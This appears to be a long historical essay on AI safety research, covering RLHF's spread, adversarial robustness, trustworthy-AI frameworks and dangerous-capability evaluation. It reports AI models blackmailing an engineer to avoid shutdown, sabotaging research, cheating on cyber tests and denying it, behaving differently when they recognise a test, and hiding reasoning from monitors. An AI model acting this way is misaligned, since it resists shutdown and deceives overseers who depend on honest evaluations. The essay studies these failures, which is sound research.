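Applying RLHF to language took longer. A prototype in mid-2017 did not look promising enough to scale up. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, who hoped to move on from RLHF to supervising AI through debates, started a larger team, which finished its first project with language models a year later. After the summarising project, RLHF seemed ready for products, and some of the team began using it in them. The result was InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, which OpenAI announced in January 2022.

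ChatGPT followed in November 2022. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind before joining OpenAI, discusses this period in *What just happened?*, an essay that was online by late August 2026. He recalls that in 2021 John Schulman, another of the six, was working on WebGPT, a model that could look things up online. Schulman argued, roughly, that this was safety research because models with access to information would be more honest. A researcher who was on the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

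People carried the method between companies. Irving moved to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, where he led work on a chatbot called Sparrow. Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 and used RLHF to train their own assistant. This resembles the stage in Mullins's theory when a close group breaks up and its members take the work elsewhere, except that these researchers mostly went to companies rather than universities.

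### 25 papers, then 1,777

A 2026 keyword search of arXiv, the site where most machine learning researchers post their papers, returned 25 papers for RLHF from 2021 and 1,777 from 2025. Part of this 71-fold rise comes from a change in vocabulary. The 2017 paper used the term "human preferences" and other early researchers wrote about "reward modelling", so a search for the later name misses some of their work. The search also includes papers that criticise RLHF or mention it in passing, and it leaves out unpublished training inside companies. People also wrote many more AI papers of every kind in 2025 than in 2021.

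Even so, the handful of teams that developed the method could have written only a small fraction of 1,777 papers in one year. Most of the authors must have come from elsewhere, as we would expect if the wider field had absorbed the method. The count doesn't measure whether they also adopted the mission, because a paper on making a chatbot write better poems counts the same as one on stopping it from deceiving people.

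### Substitutes for the human judge and the reward model

By 2026 many people used "RLHF" loosely for a family of methods, because researchers had found substitutes for most of its parts. The human judge was the most expensive part. In 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a language model compares answers according to a list of written principles. This made feedback cheap and plentiful, but any mistake in the judging model can pass into the model it trains. Ngo considers Constitutional AI a departure from the original plan, because Anthropic handed more and more of the checking to AI instead of developing ways for people to do it.

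In 2023, researchers at Stanford introduced direct preference optimisation, which removes the separate reward model. In the worked example, at the best compromise with β at 1, the model gave the first answer 73% of the time and the second 27%. The natural logarithm of 73/27 is about 1, which is the difference between the rewards. The shift in a model's probabilities therefore already contains the information that a reward model would supply, so developers can adjust the language model directly until its probabilities fit people's choices.

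For mathematics and programming, developers often don't need opinions to train a model, because software can check whether a final answer is correct or a program passes its tests. The result becomes the reward. This kind of training has grown quickly, but it can encourage reward hacking because it rewards passing the check.

### Did RLHF make ChatGPT?

Christiano published his defence of RLHF in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared. He argued that researchers could hardly study the failures of human feedback until someone had made it work, and that more ambitious proposals, including debate, needed the same techniques. He also thought RLHF had contributed little to the commercial race. He believed that imitating good answers worked nearly as well, and that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good dialogue. He attributed that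 effect more to the free and convenient chat window, and to the public not knowing how good language models had already become.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He guessed that ChatGPT had brought about $10 billion of extra investment into AI, mostly because of RLHF. Christiano found the figure unreasonable until Habryka explained that he was comparing it with total AI investment of $200–500 billion a year. Christiano thought an increase of 2–5% was plausible, and estimated that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed human-level AI by one to four weeks. Habryka thought the extra investment would do more harm than this estimate implied, because much of it would go directly towards building human-level AI.

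The closest thing to a test came from two versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI released before ChatGPT. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the answers that human reviewers had rated highest, and text-davinci-003 with a reward model and reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen comparisons suggesting that text-davinci-003 was better by a real but modest amount. Another commenter had been unimpressed by conversations with text-davinci-002 and found ChatGPT much better on the day it came out. OpenAI may also have changed the training data, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the training method. Both versions of GPT-3 were trained on human ratings, so comparing them can only show the value of the reinforcement learning step, not of human feedback as a whole.

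Ngo answers Christiano with the results of InstructGPT, as part of a wider argument that alignment research had become hard to distinguish from research that makes AI more capable. OpenAI's labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Ngo adds that the larger model had already had supervised fine-tuning, which would make the result strong evidence that imitation is a poor substitute for RLHF. But the OpenAI sentence he quotes mentions only GPT-3, and if it meant the model without fine-tuning, the result shows the combined effect of training on examples and on comparisons. Ngo also reports the researcher Beth Barnes's objection that the smaller model had probably overfitted to the tastes of the labellers who judged it.

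His second example is Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023, which became notorious for unhinged replies. Ngo writes that Microsoft had not trained it with RLHF. Habryka had used the same example in 2023, calling Sydney "economically unviable", but he relied on the writer Gwern's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's founder, offers better evidence. He had expected Sparrow's training to fail because it seemed too easy, and concluded afterwards that "you needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

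Christiano seems to have underestimated how much RLHF improved chatbots. It is harder to tell how much RLHF sped up the AI race, because that depends on how soon someone else would have developed it. Christiano thought this was bound to happen, and that avoiding RLHF would only have led people to underestimate AI until progress came in a more sudden jump. Ngo replies that people used this kind of argument to defend speeding up whichever part of AI they worked on. He also points out that anyone else who developed it first would probably have been another researcher worried about AI safety, since such researchers led the early work at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. This is a serious problem for Christiano's defence, because if the same small circle did the work everywhere, its members had more power to delay it than they thought.

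Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising AI whose work people can't easily check, replied to Ngo in the comments. He agreed that the argument about sudden jumps looked weak in retrospect, but defended RLHF as the right first step. He argued that if researchers had started with debates between AI systems and the method had seemed to work, they could not have known whether the debates had helped or the human judgements alone had, because they would have had no simpler method for comparison. Marks also thought progress on alignment would inevitably help to sell AI, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment problems. When another commenter told Ngo that Yudkowsky had liked the early research, Ngo said this moved him slightly towards thinking RLHF had been a reasonable bet at the time.

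### What alignment training achieved by 2026

RLHF worked well enough for chatbots that developers relied on it when they began to turn chatbots into agents. Anthropic found limits to this approach when it tested its Claude 4 models in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI agent reading a company's email learned that an engineer was about to shut it down and was having an affair, and some models threatened to reveal the affair.

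In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether Anthropic's training had accidentally encouraged blackmail or had merely failed to cover such situations. They concluded that gaps in coverage were mostly responsible. The great majority of Claude 4's alignment training had been RLHF on ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. They think that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned from text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In a related test, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

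They then gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of extra training and averaged its results on three tests in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Rate of harmful choices |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its values | About 3% |
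| A larger set of the dilemmas with explanations | About 1% |
| A much smaller set of conversations in which it advises people on their own dilemmas | About 1% |

Good examples alone achieved surprisingly little, even though they closely resembled the test. Kutasov and colleagues also tried selecting examples with the preference model, Anthropic's reward model for RLHF, which worked even worse. They believe that the preference model, like Claude itself, was poor at judging how an agent should behave in such situations. This is a basic weakness of learned rewards, because more training can't teach a standard that the reward model lacks.

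The most encouraging result came from training on conversations in which a person faced a dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. These conversations were much less like the test than the dilemmas used in other training, and they needed about a twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of dilemmas. The resulting model also did best on a broader automated audit. Training on dilemmas like those in the test reduced misbehaviour on the test so much that a developer relying on it would have thought the problem almost solved, but it did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits.

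Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories about AI systems behaving well. None of this text was about blackmail, but it cut the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that models given identical alignment training could end up with different values if they had first read different descriptions of how an AI should behave, so the same examples of good behaviour can evidently teach models different reasons for it.

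AI can now do much of the work of fixing alignment failures that are easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods significantly reduced all ten and carried over to a test the agents had not used, to longer audits, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, given up to eight hours, did worse. But Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had public benchmarks, so they could score whether a method worked, which is not yet possible for scalable oversight.

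Kutasov and colleagues don't think their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewarded cheating, and they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they didn't test. A later assessment from the same company, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026), is more pessimistic. Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues had also found that the most obvious kind of training barely generalised. But their experiments used older models in artificial scenarios, while Lindsey wrote after Claude and other systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to conceal forbidden actions.

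Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Reading that reasoning is therefore a less reliable way for developers to catch what training has missed. Lindsey's team long aimed to explain fully how neural networks work, but now concentrates on detecting misbehaviour from a model's internal activity and tracing its causes.

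## Robustness and trustworthy AI, 2013–2026

Robustness and trustworthy AI began as engineering and policy concerns, and AI safety joined them later, whereas RLHF started among safety researchers and spread to the rest of machine learning. Robustness is a model's ability to keep performing correctly when its inputs are unusual or deliberately altered. Spam filter developers were dealing with this problem by 2004, and in 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues listed robustness as one of four categories of safety problems. Policymakers and researchers use the label "trustworthy AI" to group reliability, fairness, privacy, transparency and safety.

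### How small changes add up

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported that a change people hardly noticed could make a network misclassify an image. The same change could fool a second network trained on different images. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that needs only arithmetic. Take a simple classifier that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If the total is above zero, it labels the picture a cat. Suppose the picture consists of 1,000 brightness values between 0 and 1, and every weight has a size of 0.01, though some are negative. Now someone changes each value by 0.03, always in the direction that lowers the total. The total falls by:

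1,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.3

A picture that scored 0.2 now scores −0.1, so the classifier no longer labels it a cat, although no single value has changed much. If each value had gone up or down at random, the changes would mostly have cancelled out, and the score would typically have moved by about 0.01. A model can therefore classify a grainy photograph correctly and misclassify one that looks perfect. The problem is worse for more detailed pictures, because the same small change to each value adds up over more values.

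*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reported that deep networks behave least like a simple sum in exactly the directions that produce adversarial examples. This counts against Goodfellow and colleagues' account of why deep networks fail. The arithmetic shows only that even a very simple model can have adversarial examples.

A newer explanation of adversarial examples is that networks' concepts are far too broad. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) estimated that, among small images made of 3,072 numbers, real pictures of cats vary in only about 20 independent ways, while the images that a standard network confidently labels as cats vary in about 3,060. Some of those images look like random noise to a person. Almost any picture of a dog is therefore very close to an image that the network labels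 as a cat. Among 18 networks, those with narrower concepts were harder to fool.

### Training for the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters, θ, to make its average loss L as small as possible. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed making the worst loss small instead:

minimise over θ: average over examples (x, y) of [ maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

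Here x is an image, y is its correct label, and δ is any change within a fixed limit, such as 0.03 per input. The inner step searches for the allowed change that most increases the model's error. The outer step adjusts the model to reduce its error on the changed image.

This objective and ordinary training can select different models. Suppose a second classifier uses only 100 of the 1,000 inputs, again with weights of size 0.01, and gives the same cat picture a score of 0.15. Ordinary training selects the first classifier because its score of 0.2 is further on the correct side of zero. But the worst allowed change lowers the first classifier's score to −0.1 and the second's by only 0.03, to 0.12, so worst-case training selects the second. Some of the inputs the second classifier ignores would have helped it classify unaltered images, so robustness can reduce accuracy on those images.

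Mądry and colleagues valued the objective mainly because it defines success. If the worst loss on an image is close to zero, no allowed change can fool the model on that image. In practice, researchers can only search for the worst change and may miss it. Mądry and colleagues invited others to try to break their models. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, their best model classified 46% of the images correctly under the strongest attacks they tried.

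### A productive benchmark

Any research group could now take the same photographs and limit and try to beat 46%. Carlini kept a list of papers on adversarial examples that had 13,697 entries when it stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A research group at Waseda then trained a classifier on his list to continue it, and had found another 2,806 papers by 1 September 2026.

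Many of the reported successes did not last. A model may have withstood an attack only because the attack was weak. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) counted 18 proposed defences that other researchers had since shown to be less robust than reported. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) responded with a public leaderboard that tests models against a standard set of strong attacks.

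*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best CIFAR-10 model on that leaderboard classifies 75.28% of images correctly under attack. This is a large improvement on 46%, even allowing for the difference in tests, but the model still misclassifies about a quarter of the images when they are altered in ways that people would barely see. Bunzel's main complaint is that papers seldom report how much accuracy on unaltered images is lost by making models robust. On the leaderboard's four tests, robust models were on average between 3.5 and 17.5 percentage points less accurate on these images than ordinary models of the same or a similar design. All the CIFAR-10 entries date from 2018 to 2024, which suggests that researchers had begun to lose interest in this contest, though they were still writing hundreds of papers a month on adversarial examples.

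### The knocked-over stop sign

Goodfellow, who had helped to define the problem, also criticised what it had become. He, Gilmer and their colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would have to keep their changes invisible, and found no convincing example. Papers often mentioned a vandal who subtly alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that the vandal could just knock the sign over. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind sometimes blows them down. Spammers don't need to make subtle changes to an existing message either, since they can write a new one.

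Goodfellow and his earlier co-authors meant the restriction to small changes as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that any solution would carry over to harder problems. But the best solutions trained models directly on the measure used for evaluation and did not seem to help with other kinds of change. The clear rules had made papers easy to write, whether or not the work made any product safer. Operations research drifted similarly once referees found theorems easier to check than warehouse projects.

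Gilmer and colleagues also objected to the loss of accuracy. A less accurate model makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs, which an attacker can also exploit. In one comparison they reproduced, a robust model was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. In the paper, Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about some of this. He thought the number of possible errors usually mattered less than how easily an attacker could find and repeat one. He also defended research on small changes as basic science that might later become useful for security.

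### From misread images to harmful answers

Language models gave researchers the realistic attackers that Gilmer and colleagues had wanted, but they also made progress harder to measure. Rando, Zhang and two colleagues, including Carlini, argue in *Position* (2025) that the problems are now harder to define, solve and evaluate. One example is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce harmful content despite its safeguards. An image classifier is wrong if it labels a cat as a dog, but nobody has a formal definition of "harmful". The 0.03 limit also has no natural equivalent here, because a user can type anything.

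Researchers often use one language model to judge whether another's answers are harmful. If a company protects its chatbot with a filter that works much like the judge, the filter will block every answer the judge would mark as harmful. The chatbot will then get a nearly perfect score, even though the filter and the judge may miss the same dangerous answers. A chatbot that refuses every request would also score very well on safety, but it would be useless. Companies update their models without announcing it, so another team may be unable to repeat the test.

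Rando and colleagues discuss several objections to their view. One is that the field has finally taken on real security problems, which were bound to be messier. Another is that newer models are harder to attack. They accept that this may be true of typical attacks but see hardly any improvement in the worst case, and a rare failure does more damage as models become more capable. They recommend that researchers who want scientific understanding return to narrow, well-defined problems. This partly defends the kind of research that Gilmer and colleagues had criticized seven years earlier, though Rando and colleagues want authors to state whether a paper aims at scientific understanding or real security.

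### Two lists for trustworthy AI

Governments needed a broader idea of safety than either robustness to small changes or resistance to jailbreaks. In April 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, which mostly match the European requirements.

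| European expert group, 2019 | Closest characteristics in NIST's framework, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | None of its own |
| Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced |
| Transparency | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
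| Societal and environmental well-being | None of its own |
| Accountability | Accountable and transparent |

Both documents cover a small part of the founders' concern with loss of control. The European group's checklist covers whether developers have provided a stop button or another way to abort an operation. The American framework mentions, under "safe", the ability to shut down or modify a system that departs from its intended behaviour. But both treat the switch as something a developer installs. The office robot that disconnected its off switch to earn more points would have passed this check, because it was delivered with a working switch. The European group also mentioned superintelligence as a possible long-term concern, and noted that many people thought it unrealistic.

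The revisions under way in the United States mostly concern other parts of the list. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. This change concerns fairness and social effects far more than human control. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, April 2026) outlines a version of the framework for critical infrastructure, which uses AI in industrial control systems, among other places.

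On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft guide to attacks on AI systems, with a new focus on agents. The announcement uses "Super Intelligence (SI)" where the agency used to write "AI", apparently as a new name for AI in general. The founders used "superintelligence" for a machine that people might be unable to stop, whereas the draft is about protecting AI systems from human attackers.

Europe has moved closer to the founders' concern. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to ensure that a person can interrupt high-risk systems. A code of practice published in July 2025 goes further and lists loss of control among the risks that developers of the most capable general-purpose models should assess.

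### Safe AI at the National Science Foundation

American academics set out their own definition of safe AI in February 2025, at a workshop for researchers with grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF). The grants came from the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, which the NSF ran with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, according to the workshop's report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025). Open Philanthropy, AI safety's largest donor, was therefore helping to pay established academics for safety research. Most of the grant-holders came from control theory, the study of computer-controlled machines, or formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a system meets its specification.

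The participants divided safety into three kinds. Safety with respect to a system's state means certain things never happen, such as a car exceeding the speed limit or a drone hitting the ceiling. Safety with respect to adversaries covers robustness. Safety with respect to people includes whether a system can explain its behaviour and its limits, and they thought a correct prediction made for the wrong reasons should count as unsafe. Some also spoke of avoiding catastrophic failures, but none of the three kinds covers a system that resists correction.

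The participants agreed that safety depends on context. A robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of someone who needs care. This makes safety hard to define in general, which may be one reason the examples are so concrete. A control theorist can write a speed limit as a formula and prove that a controller will stay within it, but nobody has a comparable formula for keeping control of a machine more capable than its operators.

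The workshop report argues for public funding because companies find it hard to make money from safety and so give it less priority. It also concedes that much of the existing research on robustness uses "narrow and artificial threat models", while cameras outside the laboratory have to cope with rain and fog. By 2025, Gilmer and colleagues' complaint was part of the case for a new research programme.

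### What the older subjects can contribute

AI safety had few accepted ways to show that a system was safe, but engineers had been developing such methods for decades. *Science of Safe AI* lists safety standards and guidance for self-driving cars, medical devices and aircraft, some from regulators that can keep an unsafe product off the market. Engineers also use formal verification, which can prove that a network behaves correctly for every input in a stated range. Testing cannot do this. The report gives the example of networks designed to stop unmanned aircraft from colliding with other aircraft. Researchers compare their verification tools in an annual competition. Such proofs are hard to scale up, so for larger systems researchers have to rely more on statistical guarantees, which can miss rare events, or on monitoring a system while it runs.

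Monitoring is probably the most useful of these methods for the founders' problem, because it does not depend on why a system misbehaves. A device that stops a drone from rising above three metres works equally well whether the cause of the climb is a gust of wind, an attacker or a badly chosen goal. However, somebody must be able to specify the dangerous action in advance, and the drone must be unable to disable the device. The founders doubted that people could count on either condition with a machine much more capable than they are.

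Robustness also bears directly on alignment. During RLHF, a language model can find answers that the reward model overrates, much as an attacker finds pictures that a classifier mislabels. Gilmer and colleagues treat adversarial robustness as an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people make it a target. The law fits the overrated answers too, because training makes the reward model's score a target. Salvatore and colleagues call adversarial examples a "warmup problem" for alignment. They argue that making a model behave well for every possible text may be even harder than making it recognise a cat in every possible picture, which researchers have failed to do in more than a decade. Rando and colleagues similarly see little hope of solving the vaguer problems of language models if researchers cannot solve the precise ones.

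### An easier question

Robustness research is a useful warm-up for AI safety only if its lessons carry over, and the evidence on this is discouraging. Training models against one kind of small change to their inputs did little to protect them against other kinds. Models can also improve a great deal on robustness benchmarks without sorting images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), Salvatore and colleagues found that even the most robust networks still had concepts far broader than people's, with signs of human-like perception only in the few narrowest classes.

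Even a complete solution to robustness would not answer the founders' main question. Researchers who study robustness assume that someone knows the correct answer and that failures come from unusual inputs or an attacker. The founders worried about a system with the wrong objective, acting in situations where people might not know the correct answer. If engineers made the office robot perfectly robust without changing its reward, it would still disconnect its off switch, and changes in lighting would not prevent it.

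Robustness is still a worthwhile subject, and most of its researchers never set out to prevent loss of control. The substitution happens when a funder or a government counts their papers as progress on loss of control, the founders' problem. Such papers would count as AI safety under the definition Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose, which covers every harm from AI, but they would not show whether a capable system will accept correction.

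Researchers who study AI's effects on people have a similar complaint. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. It argues that the dominant frameworks put technical problems in alignment, robustness and security first, and neglect harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. Technical researchers in the survey tended to value studies of people less than their colleagues did, although some criticised their own field for reducing complicated harms to one number. One interviewee complained of an "obsession with a single metric". Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through one conference, so the survey may not represent the field. But the complaint fits the history of robustness, in which researchers did far more work on the limit of 0.03 per input than the threat from realistic attackers justified.

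## Evaluation becomes a science and a government task, 2022–2026

Evaluation science is the study of how to measure what AI systems can do and how they behave, and how far to trust the measurements. People who test AI for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, started with a threat and had to invent a way to score it, whereas robustness researchers had a precise score before they had a realistic threat. Between 2022 and 2026, testing for dangerous capabilities spread from a few small nonprofits to AI companies and governments.

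### From nonprofits to governments

In 2022 Beth Barnes started ARC Evals, one of the first groups to specialise in these tests. Evaluators examined GPT-4 and Claude before their release. A second specialist group, Apollo Research, opened in 2023. That November the British government founded the AI Safety Institute, where Krueger was later a research director, and the United States set up its own institute at about the same time.

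*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the British institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, and ten other countries have created similar bodies. Nonprofits around the world now use the British institute's testing tools, so methods have also passed from government back to the kind of group that began the work. The institute controls its own posts, which Bostrom's institute at Oxford never did, but it has no legal power to make AI companies share their models and depends on their goodwill for access.

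### A break-in, from threat to decision

Suppose a company is about to release a model and worries that criminals will use it to break into businesses' networks. Evaluators can't test that directly, so they build 50 practice networks and hide a file in each. The model gets hacking tools and one attempt at each network. It retrieves 12 files, a score of 24%. The company had decided in advance to add safeguards if the score reached 30%, so it releases the model without them.

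The practice networks may be easier to attack than real ones because nobody is watching them for intruders. They may also be harder to attack if the evaluators cut off the model's internet access for safety, since criminals would have that access.

With only 50 tasks, a score of 24% is compatible with a true success rate from about 12% to 36%, a range that includes the company's threshold. Allowing only one attempt also understates the risk. If the model can break into a particular network one time in 20, a single attempt will nearly always fail, but a criminal who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting in.

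The model may also have cheated instead of doing the task. The British institute tested five leading models for cheating on cyber tasks, and all five cheated, according to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Most would not admit it when asked. In the break-in example, the model might have found 5 of the 12 files in a folder that the evaluators forgot to delete, and so shown hacking skill on only 7 networks. It might still have been able to break into the other 5, since it may have cheated only because that was quicker.

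Tests of how a model chooses to behave have a further weakness, because the model may recognise them. Suppose a model would help a thief in 20% of real cases but always refuses when it recognises a test. If it recognises three out of four tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 5%. More realistic tests would reduce the error, but a more capable model may be better at spotting them.

The person deciding whether to release the model faces all this uncertainty. A score below the threshold shows only that these evaluators, with these tools and this much time, did not get the model to exceed it.

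### Construct validity

Psychologists have worked on similar problems for decades, since nobody can observe a personality trait directly. They ask whether a test has construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines this for AI benchmarks as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about what the benchmark is supposed to measure. It separates the phenomenon, the task, the metric and the claim. In the break-in example, these are the ability to hack real businesses, the practice networks, the share of files retrieved, and the company's conclusion that it needs no extra safeguards.

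Bean and 28 other experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 8% of the benchmarks concerned alignment. Most defined the phenomenon they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than a tenth used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review gives the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score may not predict how it handles larger numbers. When two reviewers read the same paper, they agreed only moderately, so the percentages are approximate.

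Safety benchmarks have the same faults and some additional ones. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 of them. Of these, 170 tested only for known risks with prepared triggers, such as a fixed list of jailbreaks, and two looked for risks nobody had anticipated. Four-fifths relied mainly or entirely on pass–fail rates. Only 36 distinguished degrees of harm, so most would count an insulting joke and instructions for making nerve gas as one failure each.

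Yu and colleagues suggest adjusting a score for how often people actually make each kind of request:

exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

On one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content, so its failure rate was about seven times as high for sexual content. But self-harm made up 0.05% of a sample of real requests and sexual content 5.93%, so by this formula users would encounter failures on sexual content about 800 times as often. (Yu and colleagues report a lower exposure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from their formula.) The adjustment leaves out severity, and one failure about self-harm could matter more than hundreds about sexual content.

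### The safetywashing study

A benchmark can also give consistent results while measuring something other than safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) suspected that many safety benchmarks mostly measured general ability. If so, a company could train a larger model and advertise its higher score as progress on safety. This criticism came from inside the field, since Hendrycks, who co-wrote the 2021 list of safety problems, contributed the idea for the study.

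Ren and colleagues first calculated a single score for each model's general capability. They started with 26 chat models' results on 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled each benchmark to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of benchmark results that varied most between models. If there were only two benchmarks, and the same models tended to do well on both, each would get a weight of about 0.71. A model one standard deviation above average on the first and 0.6 above on the second would then score about 1.1. With all 12 benchmarks, the score accounted for 71% of the variation between chat models.

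The next step was to compare the models' order on capability with their order on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation. When there are no ties, it is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models, listed from most to least capable, rank second, first, third, fifth and fourth on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Identical rankings give 1 and exactly opposite ones give −1.

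The table shows some of the results for chat models. In every row, a higher benchmark score means a safer model.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, in research on scalable oversight | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people would prefer in conversation | 0.79 |
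| Human jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding social bias | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated strongly with capability. The ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. By this standard, TruthfulQA was no more distinct from general ability than one capability benchmark is from another.

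Even the choice of formula could change how closely a measure tracked the share of questions that language models answered correctly. Ren and colleagues tried two measures of calibration, the accuracy of a model's stated confidence. The Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with the share of correct answers, while the root-mean-square calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score improves when a model gets more answers right, even if its stated confidence is no more accurate.

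Ren and colleagues named three sources of safetywashing. People assume that research by a well-known safety team is safety research, companies want good publicity, and academics describe their work as safety research to appeal to grant-makers. The third is a familiar effect of patronage, like the one Raymond Mack admitted to in 1969.

They went further and concluded that alignment theory, which derives current research problems from distant dangers, was a counterproductive guide for machine learning. Their data can't support a conclusion that broad. They had shown only that the available benchmarks often failed to isolate what the theorists cared about, which a theorist might well accept.

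### What a high correlation leaves open

Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the models, so if all five models in the example gave dangerous medical advice twice as often, ρ would still be 0.8. A hospital choosing a model needs to know how often it gives such advice. Ren and colleagues reasonably advise researchers not to work on problems that larger models will solve anyway, but a hospital has to decide about the model it has now.

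Some tests are even meant to correlate strongly with capability. Knowledge useful for biological weapons rises steeply as models become more capable, and evaluators want to detect that before a release. Ren and colleagues accept this, and consider such benchmarks generally safe from safetywashing because more capable models score worse on them. A high correlation therefore discredits the specific claim that a better score shows progress on safety beyond what greater capability would bring. The Brier score, for instance, is still useful for comparing two calibration methods on the same model. But Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers would keep following a rule about proper use, because those working on image robustness once used measures that controlled for capability and gradually stopped using them.

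The capability score is also open to question. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026), who co-wrote the review of 445 benchmarks, applied measurement theory to results from a public leaderboard and found that such capability scores tend to be a proxy for model size. The 2024 results look consistent with this, since ETHICS and TruthfulQA had almost the same correlation with training compute as with capability. ETHICS may therefore track capability partly because larger models do better on most tasks. Kearns proposes a model in which size influences several separate capabilities, which in turn influence scores. This model predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than the method based on principal components.

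### Agents that look safe

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four safety benchmarks for agents, using up to 22 models. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to read records of an agent's actions and say whether they were safe. Its main score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records the model catches):

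F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

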